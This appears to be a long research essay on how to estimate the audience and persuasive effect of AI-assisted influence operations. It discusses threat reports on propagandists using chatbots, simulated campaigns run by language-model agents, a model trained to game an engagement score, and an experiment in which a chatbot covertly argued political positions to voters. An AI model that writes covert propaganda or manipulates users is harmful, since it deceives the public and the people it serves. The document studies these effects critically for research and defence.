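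Some uses of AI have no audience of their own. According to DiResta, Anthropic's September 2026 threat report describes Iranian state propagandists who had Claude write the guiding principles for their campaigns and help plan the funeral of the Supreme Leader. It also describes a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, part of Russia's state media, who used Claude to produce articles in bulk. An audience figure for the Iranian principles would have to cover every campaign that followed them.

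### Which audiences could a network model have estimated?

OpenAI's reports on the false institute and Stop News give totals, as does Graphika's review. None of the three includes follower lists or reshare trees, so a reader can't use them to make a network-position estimate. Even with that data, such an estimate would have suited only some of the campaigns:

| Campaign | Evidence of its audience | Would follow links have helped? |
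|---|---|---|
| False institute (low Category Three) | Views, follower counts, investigators' judgement | On X, yes. On Telegram, only with subscriber lists |
| Dark Clark's school hoax (Category Five) | Press reports, a politician's response, operatives' claims | No, since it spread through schools and news sites |
| Bogus Bylines articles (Category Four) | Number of articles, one outlet's follower count | Only for posts that linked to the articles |
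| Bogus Bylines comments (Category Two) | Likes, views, replies | Only partly, since the audience depends on where the comments appeared |
| Stop News (Category Two) | Views, likes, followers, retweets | On X, yes. On TikTok, mostly no |
| Shadow Play (not rated by Graphika) | Views, subscribers, comments | Only for subscribers, not for viewers who found the videos another way |

For the X accounts, an investigator would have to save the follower lists before the platform removed the accounts. Publishing the lists would expose ordinary users who had followed a fake account without knowing it was fake. The investigator could instead publish the number of people who followed exactly one of the accounts, exactly two, and so on. The reach formula for the five sharers needs only these numbers and a viewing rate.

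### Campaigns that don't need a large audience

A campaign with a small audience hasn't necessarily failed. In April 2025, Anthropic reported on a business that used Claude to run fake personas promoting political narratives for its clients. Anthropic concluded that investigators needed new frameworks "centered around relationship building and community integration", in addition to the Breakout Scale.

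*Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations*, a 2026 paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, takes up this proposal. It accepts the Breakout Scale for campaigns meant to go viral, but argues that the scale gives misleading ratings to campaigns that can succeed without wide exposure or engagement. A persona that spends a year winning the trust of a forum's moderators would stay in Category One, even if the moderators began removing posts that the persona's client disliked.

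The proposed replacement also considers conversations between individual people and an AI, how far fake personas have become part of a community, and information inherent to the models. The last of these would include false claims that a chatbot absorbed from its training data and repeats to users.

The paper applies this framework to cases that the Breakout Scale handles poorly. These cases can show the old scale's gaps, but they are a weak test of the new one's accuracy. Campaigns with effects known from other evidence would be a stronger test. Still, the Vague Focus campaign supports the paper's criticism of the Breakout Scale. OpenAI rated the campaign's public posts at the low end of Category Two, but had too little evidence to assess its social engineering (deceiving particular people to get something from them).

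Cascade models also predict how many people see a message, but not how much it influences them. Suppose a persona writes 50 comments in a group whose 40 members read everything. The comments get 2,000 impressions and reach 40 people. A post that 2,000 people each see once gets the same number of impressions but has 50 times the reach. A model can predict all of these figures correctly, but it doesn't follow that the post had 50 times the influence.

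Standard cascade models also treat the social graph as fixed, so they miss a persona that is slowly building an audience. If the persona grows from 50 followers to 2,000 by chatting about gardening, no political message has spread, but its next post could reach 40 times as many followers. Unlike the Breakout Scale, a network measure can capture this change if the analyst saves follower lists at regular intervals. The analyst could also use the lists to check whether the new followers belong to the community the campaign is trying to enter.

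Follow links can't show how many people see a false claim from a chatbot, because the chatbot gives it to each person directly rather than through a cascade of shares. If a million people ask a chatbot the same question and 2% of the answers repeat a false claim, 20,000 people see it. Only the company that runs the chatbot can count the answers.

### Weak campaigns or hidden ones?

Most of these operations have received low ratings. None of the first five that OpenAI reported scored above two, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024), and few have since. OpenAI's June 2026 report included two operations that probably originated in China. OpenAI placed one, "Tech and Tariffs", in Category One and reported little or no observable engagement. The other, "Data Center Bandwagon", joined the American debate over new data centres, and OpenAI found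 no evidence that it had meaningfully spread beyond its own activity.

The simplest explanation is that most of these campaigns were weak. AI helps operators write more text and translate it better, but it doesn't solve their main problem, which is getting the text in front of people in a credible way. Nimmo made this argument to NPR in May 2024, in an interview carried by LAist. OpenAI later found that some AI-generated posts received tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch received almost none, which fits his argument. Posts from one batch are likely to be similar in quality, so the difference probably came from who posted them, how the platform ranked them, or luck.

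Bot Mutiny reports that, among the 30 covert operations OpenAI has exposed, those that got material into real media outlets tended to reach further than those that relied on fake accounts. This is partly due to how the scale is defined, because mainstream media coverage is enough on its own to place an operation in Category Four.

The low figures could also reflect how investigators find campaigns. Poor grammar, watermarked profile pictures or AI prompts left in the text exposed many of the campaigns in Graphika's review. A campaign that avoided such mistakes might be more persuasive and harder to find. An AI company can catch only operators who use its own models, and nobody monitors a model that an operator downloads and runs privately. Companies also ban some operators early, so a campaign's audience may be small because the ban worked.

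This bias could make the public record understate or overstate the average campaign's audience. Suppose there are 100 campaigns, of which 90 reach 1,000 people each and 10 reach a million each, for an average of 100,900. If investigators catch 30% of the small campaigns but only 10% of the large ones, the average among the campaigns they catch is about 36,700, or about a third of the true average. If popular campaigns attract more attention, and investigators catch 10% of the small ones and half of the large ones, the average is about 358,000, more than three times the true average.

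The evidence on a campaign's effects is also biased by how its operators use AI models. Dark Clark's operatives used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors, and these led OpenAI to an event at a Peruvian school that it might otherwise never have connected to a Russian operation. If operators use a model only to write posts, investigators have no such reports to follow up, so they could easily miss similar offline effects and rate the campaign too low.

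AI-written political material can reach a large audience. Tani (2026), in *Paid actors, AI writing*, describes American video businesses that use AI writing and paid actors to make nearly identical videos attacking Democrats, which reach millions of viewers. These are commercial businesses, so their reach is little evidence of how many covert campaigns have gone undetected. But it is a good reason not to attribute the small audiences of known campaigns to the use of AI. The covert advertising campaign described earlier also bought hundreds of millions of impressions for partly AI-generated material.

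The social media posts of campaigns that investigators have caught seem to have reached few people. An X account with 172 followers and at most four retweets per post is unlikely to have had a large hidden audience on X. There is much less evidence about articles in real news outlets, whose readers nobody has counted, and about undiscovered campaigns.

Ecologists have a method for estimating how many animals they have missed, and it could in principle help here. If two teams search independently and find n₁ and n₂ campaigns, with m in common, the estimated total is

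N = n₁ · n₂ / m.

If one team finds 30 campaigns, the other finds 20, and 10 are on both lists, the estimated total is 60, of which the teams have found 40. But investigators don't search independently. Meta, for example, disrupted activity related to the false institute after reviewing information from OpenAI. Shared leads put more campaigns on both lists, which makes the estimated total too low. The formula also assumes that all campaigns are equally easy to find, so the estimate would leave out the well-hidden ones that matter most here.

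## What do simulated campaigns show about reach as a metric?

For most of the campaigns that investigators have exposed, nobody outside the platforms knows how many people saw the material. In a simulated campaign, researchers build the platform themselves, so they can log every post each simulated user sees and count reach exactly. They can also rerun the simulation with the same population but without the campaign, which is impossible with a real election, and treat the difference between the two runs as the campaign's effect.

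Simulations are useful for testing reach as a metric because researchers can check whether campaigns with the same reach have the same effect, and whether an estimate of reach matches the simulation's log. They can't show how many people a real campaign reached.

### Running the same population twice

*IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026) simulates campaigns on a platform with 10,000 ordinary users, called civilians. Runs with a campaign also have 1,000 operators, which are accounts the campaign controls. The language model Gemma 4 31B chooses what the accounts do and writes their posts. Each design has 13 matched pairs of runs. Both runs in a pair have the same civilians, platform and measurement rules, but only one has the campaign.

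Every civilian has a score from 0 to 10 for each attitude under study, such as trust in public institutions. A post can change this score only if it appears in front of the civilian through a feed, search or another route. The simulator then creates an exposure record, and a language model acting as a judge rates the post's relevance, stance and persuasiveness, along with its confidence in the rating. A fixed formula turns these ratings into a change in the score:

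Δ = p · τ · u · r · λ · d · γ,

where p is the post's persuasiveness, τ is the civilian's trust in its source, u is a weight for that civilian, r is a weight that shrinks when the civilian sees the same post again, λ is the update rate for that attitude, d is the direction of the post, and γ is the judge's confidence.

Suppose p is 0.6, τ is 0.5, λ is 0.2, γ is 0.8, and the other factors are 1. The first exposure raises the score by 0.048. If r halves with each repeat, the third exposure adds 0.012. A post that the judge rates irrelevant adds nothing. A reach figure counts the civilian once in each case.

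The researchers measure a campaign's effect as directional lift:

L = q · [(change in average score with the campaign) − (change without it)],

where q is 1 if the campaign is trying to raise the score and −1 if it is trying to lower it. For example, if average trust falls from 6.0 to 5.5 with the campaign and from 6.0 to 5.8 without it, the lift of a campaign against trust is 0.3.

### The same reach, different lift

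In one design, a single campaign tried to raise both trust in Russia and support for eating insects. In the other, the campaign tried to lower trust in public institutions. The results were as follows:

| | Trust in Russia | Eating insects | Public institutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of civilians reached by operators | 0.494 | 0.494 | 0.494 |
| Exposures evaluated, about | 495,000 | 495,000 | 597,000 |
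| Exposures that changed the score | 33.5% | 29.3% | 90.4% |
| Directional lift | 0.130 | 0.132 | 0.336 |
| Topic's final share of civilians' posts | 2.9% | 1.0% | 42.6% |

The first two columns come from the same runs, so they share one reach figure. The third comes from separate runs, yet its reach was also 0.494, probably because both designs had the same number of civilians and operators on similar follow graphs. The lift in the third column was about two and a half times as large, but an analyst who knew only the reach would have rated the two campaigns as equal.

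Counting exposures would not have helped much either, because the public-institutions runs had only about 21% more of them, far too few to explain the gap. The runs differed more in how many exposures changed a score.

The two designs are not strictly comparable, and Olejnik and colleagues interpret them separately. One campaign divided its effort between two topics, while the other had only one. The campaigns also differed in subject and in the direction they pushed attitudes. The researchers set the update rate λ before the run, and it too can differ between attitudes. The results are therefore not evidence that damaging trust in institutions is easier than building trust in Russia.

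The simulated campaigns provide a counterexample to the idea that equal reach means equal effect. This is a fairly weak finding about the real world, because the simulator's formula allows an exposure to have no effect. The differences between matched runs were small and all three lifts were statistically significant, but neither fact changes this. Running 1,300 pairs instead of 13 would only give a more precise estimate for the same simulated population.

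The reach figure covers the whole campaign, so a civilian who had contact only with operators' posts about insects still counts towards the reach of the campaign to raise trust in Russia. An analyst comparing messages would need a separate reach figure for each message.

Olejnik and colleagues also report a "civilian-mediated reach" of 9,267 in the two-topic design and 9,391 in the other. If these figures count distinct civilians, they cover more than 90% of the population, compared with 49% for direct contact with operators. Real campaigns can also reach more people through ordinary accounts than directly, as the Russian operation on Twitter did in 2016. But the simulation's measure of civilians relaying material was close to zero in the public-institutions design, so the larger figure may include contact with posts that were barely related to the campaign.

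### When nearly everyone has been reached

A University of Murcia study, *Execution and assessment of agentic influence operations in simulated social networks* (Buitrago López, Montoro Aguilera and colleagues, 2026), used a smaller network of 1,000 agents. It defines reach as the share of ordinary agents who read at least one message from a campaign account. The campaign controlled from 4% to 45% of the accounts. The researchers ran each setting five times and also ran the network without campaign accounts.

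The study compared three kinds of campaign, each on a different topic. In one, reach was typically above 80% and often close to 100%, even when the campaign controlled few accounts. Agreement with the campaign's message rose during the simulation, but it rose almost as much without the campaign. In another, reach was just as high, but beliefs moved clearly away from the trend in the run without a campaign. Because the topics differed, this difference in effect could be due to the topic as much as to the kind of campaign.

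Without the comparison run, the first campaign would have looked much more effective. If average agreement rises from 0.50 to 0.74 with a campaign and to 0.70 without it, the campaign added only 0.04, but a before-and-after comparison would show a rise of 0.24.

Reach also becomes less informative as it approaches 100%. Suppose an agent reads 100 posts picked at random, and 4% of all posts come from the campaign. The chance of reading at least one campaign post is 1 − 0.96^100, or about 98%. If the campaign writes 45% of the posts, the chance is almost exactly 100%. Reach is practically the same in both cases, but average frequency rises from about 4 campaign posts per agent reached to 45.

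This is less of a problem on real platforms, where campaigns are much smaller relative to the population. On a platform with 50 million users, 4% of accounts would be 2 million. Few real campaigns come close to reaching everyone, so their reach figures can still differ a lot.

The study's formal measure of belief change can miss large shifts in agreement. The researchers ask each agent five questions about a statement, rescale the answers, and compute the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. If rescaling makes the five answers add up to 1, as this measure requires, an agent whose answers all rise from 0.2 to 0.8 has a belief change of zero. The finding that the first campaign added little doesn't depend on this measure, because the researchers also track average agreement directly.

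The more serious limits for a network-position measure come from how the simulated platform works. Agents see posts only from accounts they follow, with no recommendations. The researchers varied the number of campaign accounts but did not separately test where those accounts sat in the graph. The study therefore can't show whether an estimate based on position is better than counting accounts.

Position does seem to matter in other simulations. In one experiment in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026), 100 agents with fixed opinions on AI regulation talked to one another on a network. The researchers kept the number of links at each position the same but changed which agents held the best-connected positions. Depending on the arrangement, 69% to 76% of interactions were between agents on the same side. This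 share measures who talked to whom rather than reach, but the variation is a good reason to vary position in a test of reach.

### Writing for the score

A reach score can also serve as a training target. In *Engagement-Driven Content Generation with Large Language Models*, Coppolillo, Cinus and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to write posts that activate as many users as possible in a diffusion model. They used the diffusion model in place of a real audience because live experiments would have been slow. The training also rewarded readable text.

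In the diffusion model, a user engages with a post if someone they follow has posted or engaged with it and its leaning is close enough to their own opinion. A sentiment-rating program reduces each text to a single number, and the model uses nothing else about the wording, so predicted reach is easy to compute but a poor guide to a post's quality. On a network of 2,894 Twitter users who discussed a 2016 Italian referendum, the model predicted that 2,233 users would engage with a real tweet urging people to vote No. The prediction was the same for a generated text that listed objections to the referendum, some of them barely coherent.

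Where opinions favoured the topic, the small model scored about as well after training as much larger models, including ChatGPT-4o. It scored much better than them elsewhere. The larger models had not been trained on this score, so the result shows that training can raise the score, but not that the trained model's posts would do better with people.

Coppolillo and colleagues did compare the diffusion model with real data. For the most engaging tweets in a dataset about Brexit, they fitted a line relating the predicted number of active users to the actual number of retweets:

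retweets ≈ 124 + 0.04 × predicted users.

A prediction of 1,000 users therefore corresponds to about 164 retweets, and a prediction of 3,000 to about 244. When the prediction triples, the actual number of retweets rises by only about half. The predictions were far too high, as the researchers acknowledge, though tweets with higher predictions tended to get more retweets. The fitting method excludes points that lie far from the line, so the reported R² of 0.86 may overstate how closely the predictions tracked retweets.

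Real users wrote all of these tweets, and a score that ranks ordinary posts correctly can fail on posts written to maximise it. Suppose a program writes 1,000 versions of a post, each of which would reach 1,000 people, and a diffusion model estimates the reach of each version. The estimates are right on average but have a random error of 20%. The highest estimate will typically be about 1,650, but that version will still reach only 1,000 people. Training a language model on the score can make the overestimate worse, because the language model can also learn to exploit systematic errors in the diffusion model.

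An analyst who uses such a score to forecast the audience of optimised posts will therefore tend to overestimate that audience. The forecast would need checking against data not used in training. Coppolillo and colleagues also found similar levels of engagement for generated posts and real tweets, but the same diffusion model scored both, so this comparison isn't an independent check.

Estimates made after a campaign are less exposed to this problem. The reach formula for the five sharers ignores the text, so better wording can raise that estimate only if it leads more accounts to share the post. If those accounts belong to real people, the audience probably did grow, but fake sharers can still inflate the estimate.

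### Do simulated users behave like people?

In most of these studies, a language model simulates at least part of each user's behavior. *Green Bots versus Red Bots* (Al Ali, Muntean and colleagues, 2026) compares such agents with human data. The agents reproduced broad differences between political parties, but members of the same group were too similar and often matched stereotypes. In 1,080 structured dialogues, the agents' beliefs also changed more than people's do.

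If simulated agents are too easy to persuade, this distorts lift more than reach. In the Murcia study, programmed rules decide when agents read and share posts, and the language model only writes the text and answers questions about beliefs, so the reach figures would be the same if the model were twice as easy to persuade. One campaign had high reach but little lift, even with agents that are too easy to persuade. That doesn't necessarily make the finding stronger, because the agents were already moving towards the campaign's message without it, which may have left little room for further change.

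Too little variety in people's thresholds can also affect reach. In Granovetter's example, five people with thresholds of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 all end up acting. If all five had the average threshold of 2, nobody would. A simulation can therefore match a population's average threshold and still produce cascades of the wrong size.

Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, told an agent running on the language model Mistral 7B how many of the accounts it followed had shared a political post, and asked whether it would share the post too. When 2 of 10 accounts had shared, the agent did so at most 1% of the time. When 20 of 100 had, it shared between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post. The fraction of accounts that shared is the same in both cases, so a threshold model based only on that fraction can't describe these agents.

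Baumann and Starnini replaced the measured responses with an average based only on the fraction of contacts who had shared. The size of the resulting error depends on the network. On a network with a few very well-connected accounts, the predicted final number of sharers was wrong by an average of 17% to 38% of the whole network, depending on the post.

Real people may respond differently to having many contacts. Baumann and Starnini cite a study of Skype users whose fractional thresholds did not seem to depend on their number of contacts. On Twitter, people who follow many accounts are less likely to share any one message. The simulation also prompts an agent again whenever another contact shares the post. On Digg, ten friends' votes had little more effect than one, so a simulation built this way could greatly overestimate how far a similar post spreads. The measurements come from one model,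 four posts and one prompt, which gave the agent the goal of maximising engagement. Most people presumably don't have that goal.

A simulated campaign that repeats a claim could also succeed or fail depending on which model simulates the audience. Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026), in *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, tested whether repetition makes a claim seem more true to language models, as it does to people. They showed four models simulated feeds in which one claim kept appearing, then had them rate that claim and some new ones. Gemma 3 rated the repeated claims as more true. Qwen 2.5 rated them higher on truth but also on qualities such as interest, which suggests a general preference for the familiar. Llama 3.1 rated them slightly higher on truth and lower on the other qualities, and repetition had no effect on GPT-5 nano's truth ratings.

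When Ye and colleagues gave agents the same instructions for a cooperation game as either prose or a bulleted list, the choice of format changed the cooperation rate by 76 percentage points with GPT-5.2 but by only about 1 point with DeepSeek V3.2. Olejnik and colleagues say their results also depend on the model and have not been shown to hold across model families, so the lifts of 0.13 and 0.336 could be quite different with another model.

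Some simulations do better against human data. Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*, added news to the feeds of simulated Twitter users and compared the result with a field experiment that showed real YouTube users more news. They divided the rise in the share of activity involving news by the rise in the share of news shown:

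| | More news shown (percentage points) | More activity involving news (percentage points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, two posts added | 4.93 | 6.55 | 1.33 |
| Simulation, four posts added | 9.86 | 10.98 | 1.11 |
| Experiment with people | 11.99 | 16.29 | 1.36 |

The ratios are fairly close, but the experiment measured what people watched, while the simulation counted likes, comments, reposts and follows. They also used different platforms, so the match could be partly luck. I consider it moderate evidence that such simulations can predict the direction and rough strength of some effects. The result doesn't show that they can predict how many people a campaign reaches, because the researchers controlled what each agent saw.

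### Testing a follower-based estimate in a follower-based world

These simulations can be a misleading test of network-position measures, even though their logs record the true reach, because the simulator and the measure may share the same assumption. In the Murcia simulator, agents see posts only from accounts they follow. An estimate based on follow links would almost certainly do well there, because messages have no other way to reach anyone.

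Suppose the people who share post A have 10,000 distinct followers, as do the people who share post B, and 20% of these followers see the post. On a real platform, the feed also recommends B to 30,000 other people. A test would give these results:

| | Estimate from follow links | True reach in a follower-only simulator | True reach with recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
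| Post B | 2,000 | 2,000 | 32,000 |

The estimate is exactly right in the simulator but misses more than 90% of B's audience on the real platform, and running more simulations would not reveal the error.

Baumann and Starnini acknowledge a similar problem in their own work. When they replaced the language model with random draws that used its measured probabilities, the cascades closely matched those of the full simulation. They write that this is expected, because each agent's decision depends only on the post and two numbers, and they had already measured how the model responds to those inputs. The simpler fraction-based rule failed, which was more informative because it could have succeeded.

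Researchers can still use a follower-only simulator to identify a bad estimate. They could hide a third of the follower lists, leave out some of the sharers, or make some users check their feeds far more often than others, then see how far the estimate moves from the log. An estimate that fails under these conditions is unlikely to work on a real platform, which has the same problems and also recommends posts. If the estimate passes, the test shows only that it works with incomplete data when users see posts solely through follow links.

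IO Factory is better suited to such a test because civilians can also find posts through search, trends and recommendations. But the researchers choose the rules for these channels, so follow links will look like a far better guide to reach if recommendations are set to supply 5% of exposures than if they are set to supply 80%.

### A fairer test

A fair test would keep the people who build the simulator separate from those who estimate reach. The first group would run campaigns under several exposure rules, including some in which recommendations supply most of the audience, and keep the exposure log secret. The second group would get only what an outside analyst can usually collect, such as the list of sharers, some of their followers and the public engagement counts. They would have to choose their formula and viewing rate before seeing any results.

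The campaigns should also differ in where their accounts sit in the network. If the number of accounts, their follower counts and the posts stay the same, a measure that ignores position will produce the same estimate for every campaign. A network-position measure is worth the extra data only if its estimates track changes in logged reach more closely than simpler figures do, such as total follower count or view count. The researchers should score each measure on its error in the number of people reached and on how accurately it ranks the campaigns. They should also repeat the test with several language models.

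The last stage requires data from real people. Li and colleagues suggest making predictions with a simulation, then testing them in a human experiment. For reach, researchers could publish their estimates for a set of harmless posts, then compare them with a platform's count of distinct viewers or with the recorded feeds of a panel. Publishing first matters because anyone who already knows the measured reach can adjust the viewing rate until the estimate fits.

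Neither Olejnik and colleagues nor Buitrago López and colleagues tested an outsider's estimate of reach against their logs. Both simulators already record the follow graph and who saw what, so the first stage would need little new software.

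## What would an accurate audience figure say about persuasion?

Suppose a platform released the exact number of people who saw a campaign's posts. To find out how many minds the campaign changed, an analyst would still have to multiply that number by the average effect on each of those people:

total effect = people reached × average effect per person reached.

A campaign that reaches 10,000 people and raises support for its position among them by 2 percentage points gains 200 supporters. One that reaches a million people and raises support by 0.01 points gains 100, half as many from an audience 100 times as large. Both totals are net figures, so a gain of 200 could mean that 200 people started supporting the position, or that 700 started and 500 stopped.

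Small effects are also very hard to measure. If half the public supports a policy, an experiment needs about 5,000 people in each of two groups to distinguish a 2-point effect from zero at two standard errors. For a 0.01-point effect, it needs about 200 million in each group. Asking people's views beforehand lowers these numbers, but the second experiment would still be far too large to run. Even with a perfect reach figure, nobody could tell whether the larger campaign gained or lost 100 supporters.

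In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) multiplied audience size by persuasive effect for two real audiences. In their survey experiment, a persuasive video still had an effect of about 5 points after five weeks. They assumed that a real YouTube ad would have 1% of that effect, or 0.05 points. YouTube estimated that a month of such ads would reach 42 million people, which gives 21,000 votes. Chatbot conversations with all 110,000 American users of Prolific, a site that recruits people for surveys, would give 5,500 votes at the full 5-point effect.

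The 1% was the lowest of 12 experts' guesses about how much of the effect would survive outside a survey. The median guess was 14%, which would give 294,000 votes from the same 42 million viewers, and the highest was 60%, which would give 1.26 million. The estimated number of votes therefore varies by a factor of 60 even when reach is fixed.

### Experiments on AI-written persuasion

The experiments most similar to seeing a post in a feed had people read one short text. In *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025) tested messages from GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 in experiments with 4,829 Americans in late 2022. The messages raised support for policies such as a smoking ban and a carbon tax by about 2 to 4 points on a scale from 0 to 100. They worked about as well as messages by ordinary people in the two experiments that compared them. Everyone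 could move by 3 points without anyone crossing the midpoint, so a 3-point rise doesn't mean that 3 people in 100 changed sides.

Later experiments mostly used conversations. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports 76,977 responses from British adults who had discussed a political issue with one of 19 models. Talking to GPT-4o changed opinions 41% more (2.9 points) than reading a 200-word message it had written, and for GPT-4.5 the difference was 52% (3.6 points). These gaps imply that the written messages alone had an effect of about 7 points.

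Unlike some other studies, *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither interaction nor tailoring to the reader was clearly more persuasive than a generic message. But AI does seem to be very persuasive in conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that it did better than people who had prepared in advance and could win cash prizes for being persuasive.

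Much of the effect fades within weeks. In the British experiments, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, a chatbot raised support for a policy by about 13 points at first, and about 5 points of that increase remained five weeks later. At that rate, the 200 supporters in the example would fall to about 80, so a campaign's total effect depends on when the analyst measures it.

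How much a campaign persuades people also depends on the outcome measured. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models ask British adults to sign real petitions. Across two experiments with 14,779 people, a conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points. But the conversations that changed attitudes most were not the ones that produced the most signatures, so an estimate of how many people changed their minds can be a poor predictor of how many acted.

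### What happens when nobody has to pay attention

Participants in these experiments had agreed to read a text or hold a conversation, but many of the people a post reaches may scroll past it. If one in ten of the people reached reads the post, and it moves only those readers, by an average of 3 points, the average effect per person reached is 0.3 points. Multiplying reach by the experimental effect would then give a total ten times too large.

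Getting people to talk to a chatbot is harder still. Chen and colleagues ran ads on Meta's platforms offering people $1 to talk to one. The ads reached 8,253 people and led to 73 conversations in which the person wrote at least two messages, a rate of less than 1%.

The best evidence on this gap is an experiment in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026). The researchers built a chatbot platform and had 3,160 registered voters use it for ordinary tasks. For eight weeks, some voters' chatbot argued against their view on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever it could do so naturally. The rest used an unmodified chatbot, and some of them then had one openly persuasive conversation about universal basic income.

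The eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the single open conversation. On a question about paying everyone $1,500 a month, the covert effect was equivalent to 1 percentage point, which was too small to distinguish from zero, and the conversation's effect was equivalent to 21 points.

One reason is that the covert arguments often didn't arrive. Four in ten people in the covert group never had a conversation that mentioned basic income, even though the researchers added features to the platform to encourage talk about the economy. But knowing exactly who received the message would not have fixed the estimate. Being in the covert group raised the share of people who heard the chatbot argue its assigned side by 51 percentage points. An analyst who multiplied this by the effect of the open conversation would predict

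0.51 × 0.36 = 0.18 standard deviations,

which is about five times the real effect. Among people who received it, the covert message had an effect of only about 0.07. Velez and colleagues suggest that a brief mention in a conversation about something else is much weaker than a discussion of the topic itself. A post that someone scrolls past is probably more like the brief mention, though nobody can assume that the same ratio applies to a feed.

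More exposure didn't seem to increase persuasion either. Velez and colleagues used people's earlier chats to predict how many openings they would give the chatbot. The third with the most predicted openings averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest, but the effect was no larger among those with the most. Multiplying impressions by an effect per impression could therefore be even more misleading than using reach.

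Increasing persuasive effect can also reduce reach. The covert group was less willing to keep using the chatbot or recommend it to a friend. A more forceful version might have persuaded more of its users while losing others.

Reading other people's comments may have a small effect too. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026), 391 people read three comments from peers, and their views moved slightly towards more balanced positions. Language models simulated these changes poorly, which is another reason to distrust simulated figures for belief change.

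### Who received the Russian posts in 2016

The evidence on a real campaign concerns human-written posts by the Internet Research Agency, the Russian organisation whose staff posed as Americans on Twitter before the 2016 election. The estimate given earlier of 32 million potentially exposed Americans counts someone with one Russian post in their feed the same as someone with thousands.

Eady and colleagues found that 1% of their survey respondents accounted for 70% of the exposures, and 10% accounted for 98%. They identified about 787,000 posts from foreign campaigns in the respondents' feeds, 86% of them Russian. Together, these figures imply roughly the following:

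| Respondents | Share of Russian posts | Posts per person |
|---|---|---|
| Most exposed 1% (15 people) | 70% | 31,600 |
| Next 9% (135 people) | 28% | 1,400 |
| Remaining 90% (1,346 people) | 2% | 10 |

The overall average is about 450 posts per person, but almost nobody had a number close to that. These are potential exposures, so the number of posts people actually saw was lower. Most people's feeds also contained far more political material from other sources. In the last month of the campaign, the average respondent's feed had about 4 Russian posts a day, 35 from American politicians and 106 from national news media.

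The posts also went mainly to people who already agreed with them. Respondents who called themselves strong Republicans had about nine times as many Russian posts in their feeds as Democrats or independents did. Most of these Republicans were already likely to vote for Donald Trump, whom the campaign favoured.

Eady and colleagues then compared each respondent's views in April with their views just before the election, and with how they voted. They found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in policy views, perceived polarisation or voting. Their model estimated that the Russian posts had changed Trump's vote by −0.18 percentage points, with a 90% interval from −1.15 to 0.78.

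This is good evidence against a large effect on the people with the most exposure, but it can't rule out a small effect on many people. A gain for Trump of 0.1 percentage points among 32 million people would be 32,000 votes, and an effect of this size is well within the interval. Nothing in the data suggests that the posts gained those votes, but the study was too small to detect it if they had. The study was also observational, so people with more Russian posts in their feeds could have differed from others in ways the researchers didn't measure.

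### Taking reshares out of the feed

For *Reshares on Social Media Amplify Political News* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues removed all reshared posts from the Facebook feeds of randomly chosen users for three months around the 2020 US election. Cascade models describe how posts spread through reshares, so the experiment comes close to switching that process off.

Removing reshares changed exposure a lot. Iyer (2023), in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, reports that the share of untrustworthy news sources fell from 6.2% to 2.5%. People also saw less political news and clicked on fewer links to highly partisan sites. But the researchers detected no change in polarisation, trust in the media, belief in the election's legitimacy or several other attitudes. People in the sample did know less about the news, though it is unclear whether this would hold for all users.

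The result is a strong reason not to treat a fall in exposure as a fall in persuasion. It doesn't show that a particular campaign's reshared posts would have no effect, because most of the posts removed had nothing to do with any campaign. The participants' friends could still see reshares and talk about them. Participants were also unusual. Only 1.3% of the people who saw the invitation agreed to take part, and even those with normal feeds spent 73% more time on Facebook than the average American user. Three months may be too short to change views built up over years.

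### Counting reach in each community

A single reach figure doesn't show who saw a message, how often they saw it or whether they already agreed. An analyst could include some of this by splitting the audience into communities:

total effect = Σ R(c) · τ(c), summed over every community c,

where R(c) is the number of people reached in community c and τ(c) is the average effect on each of them. Suppose two campaigns each reach 10,000 people, with these invented effects:

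| Community | Reached by A | Reached by B | Effect on support | Effect on signing a petition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly agree already | 9,000 | 2,000 | 0 points | 5 points |
| Mostly undecided | 800 | 5,000 | 2 points | 1 point |
| Mostly opposed | 200 | 3,000 | 1 point | 1 point |

Campaign B gains more supporters than A (130 to 18) but fewer signatures (180 to 460). This pattern follows the petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, in which attitudes changed mostly among people who didn't already support the cause, and behaviour changed mostly among those who did.

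Follower lists can help an analyst estimate R(c). The analyst can find communities from the links between accounts, then apply the earlier reach formula to each one. The lists also give a rough idea of how often each person could have seen the message. For the Russian campaign, this breakdown would probably have shown that much of the potential exposure was among Republicans and that a few people accounted for most of it.

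A ranked feed makes the breakdown less reliable. Iyer describes another study from the same Facebook project, which compared three audiences for political news: people who could have seen a link, people who did see it, and people who engaged with it. Liberals and conservatives became more separated at each step. An estimate based on potential exposure will therefore tend to make an audience look more politically mixed than it was. For example, if a post's sharers have 3,000 followers in each of two communities, and the feed shows it to 30% of one and 10% of the other, it reaches 900 people in the first and 300 in the second. An analyst who applied the correct overall viewing rate of 20% to both communities would get the right total of 1,200 but would split it evenly, when three-quarters of the audience came from the first community.

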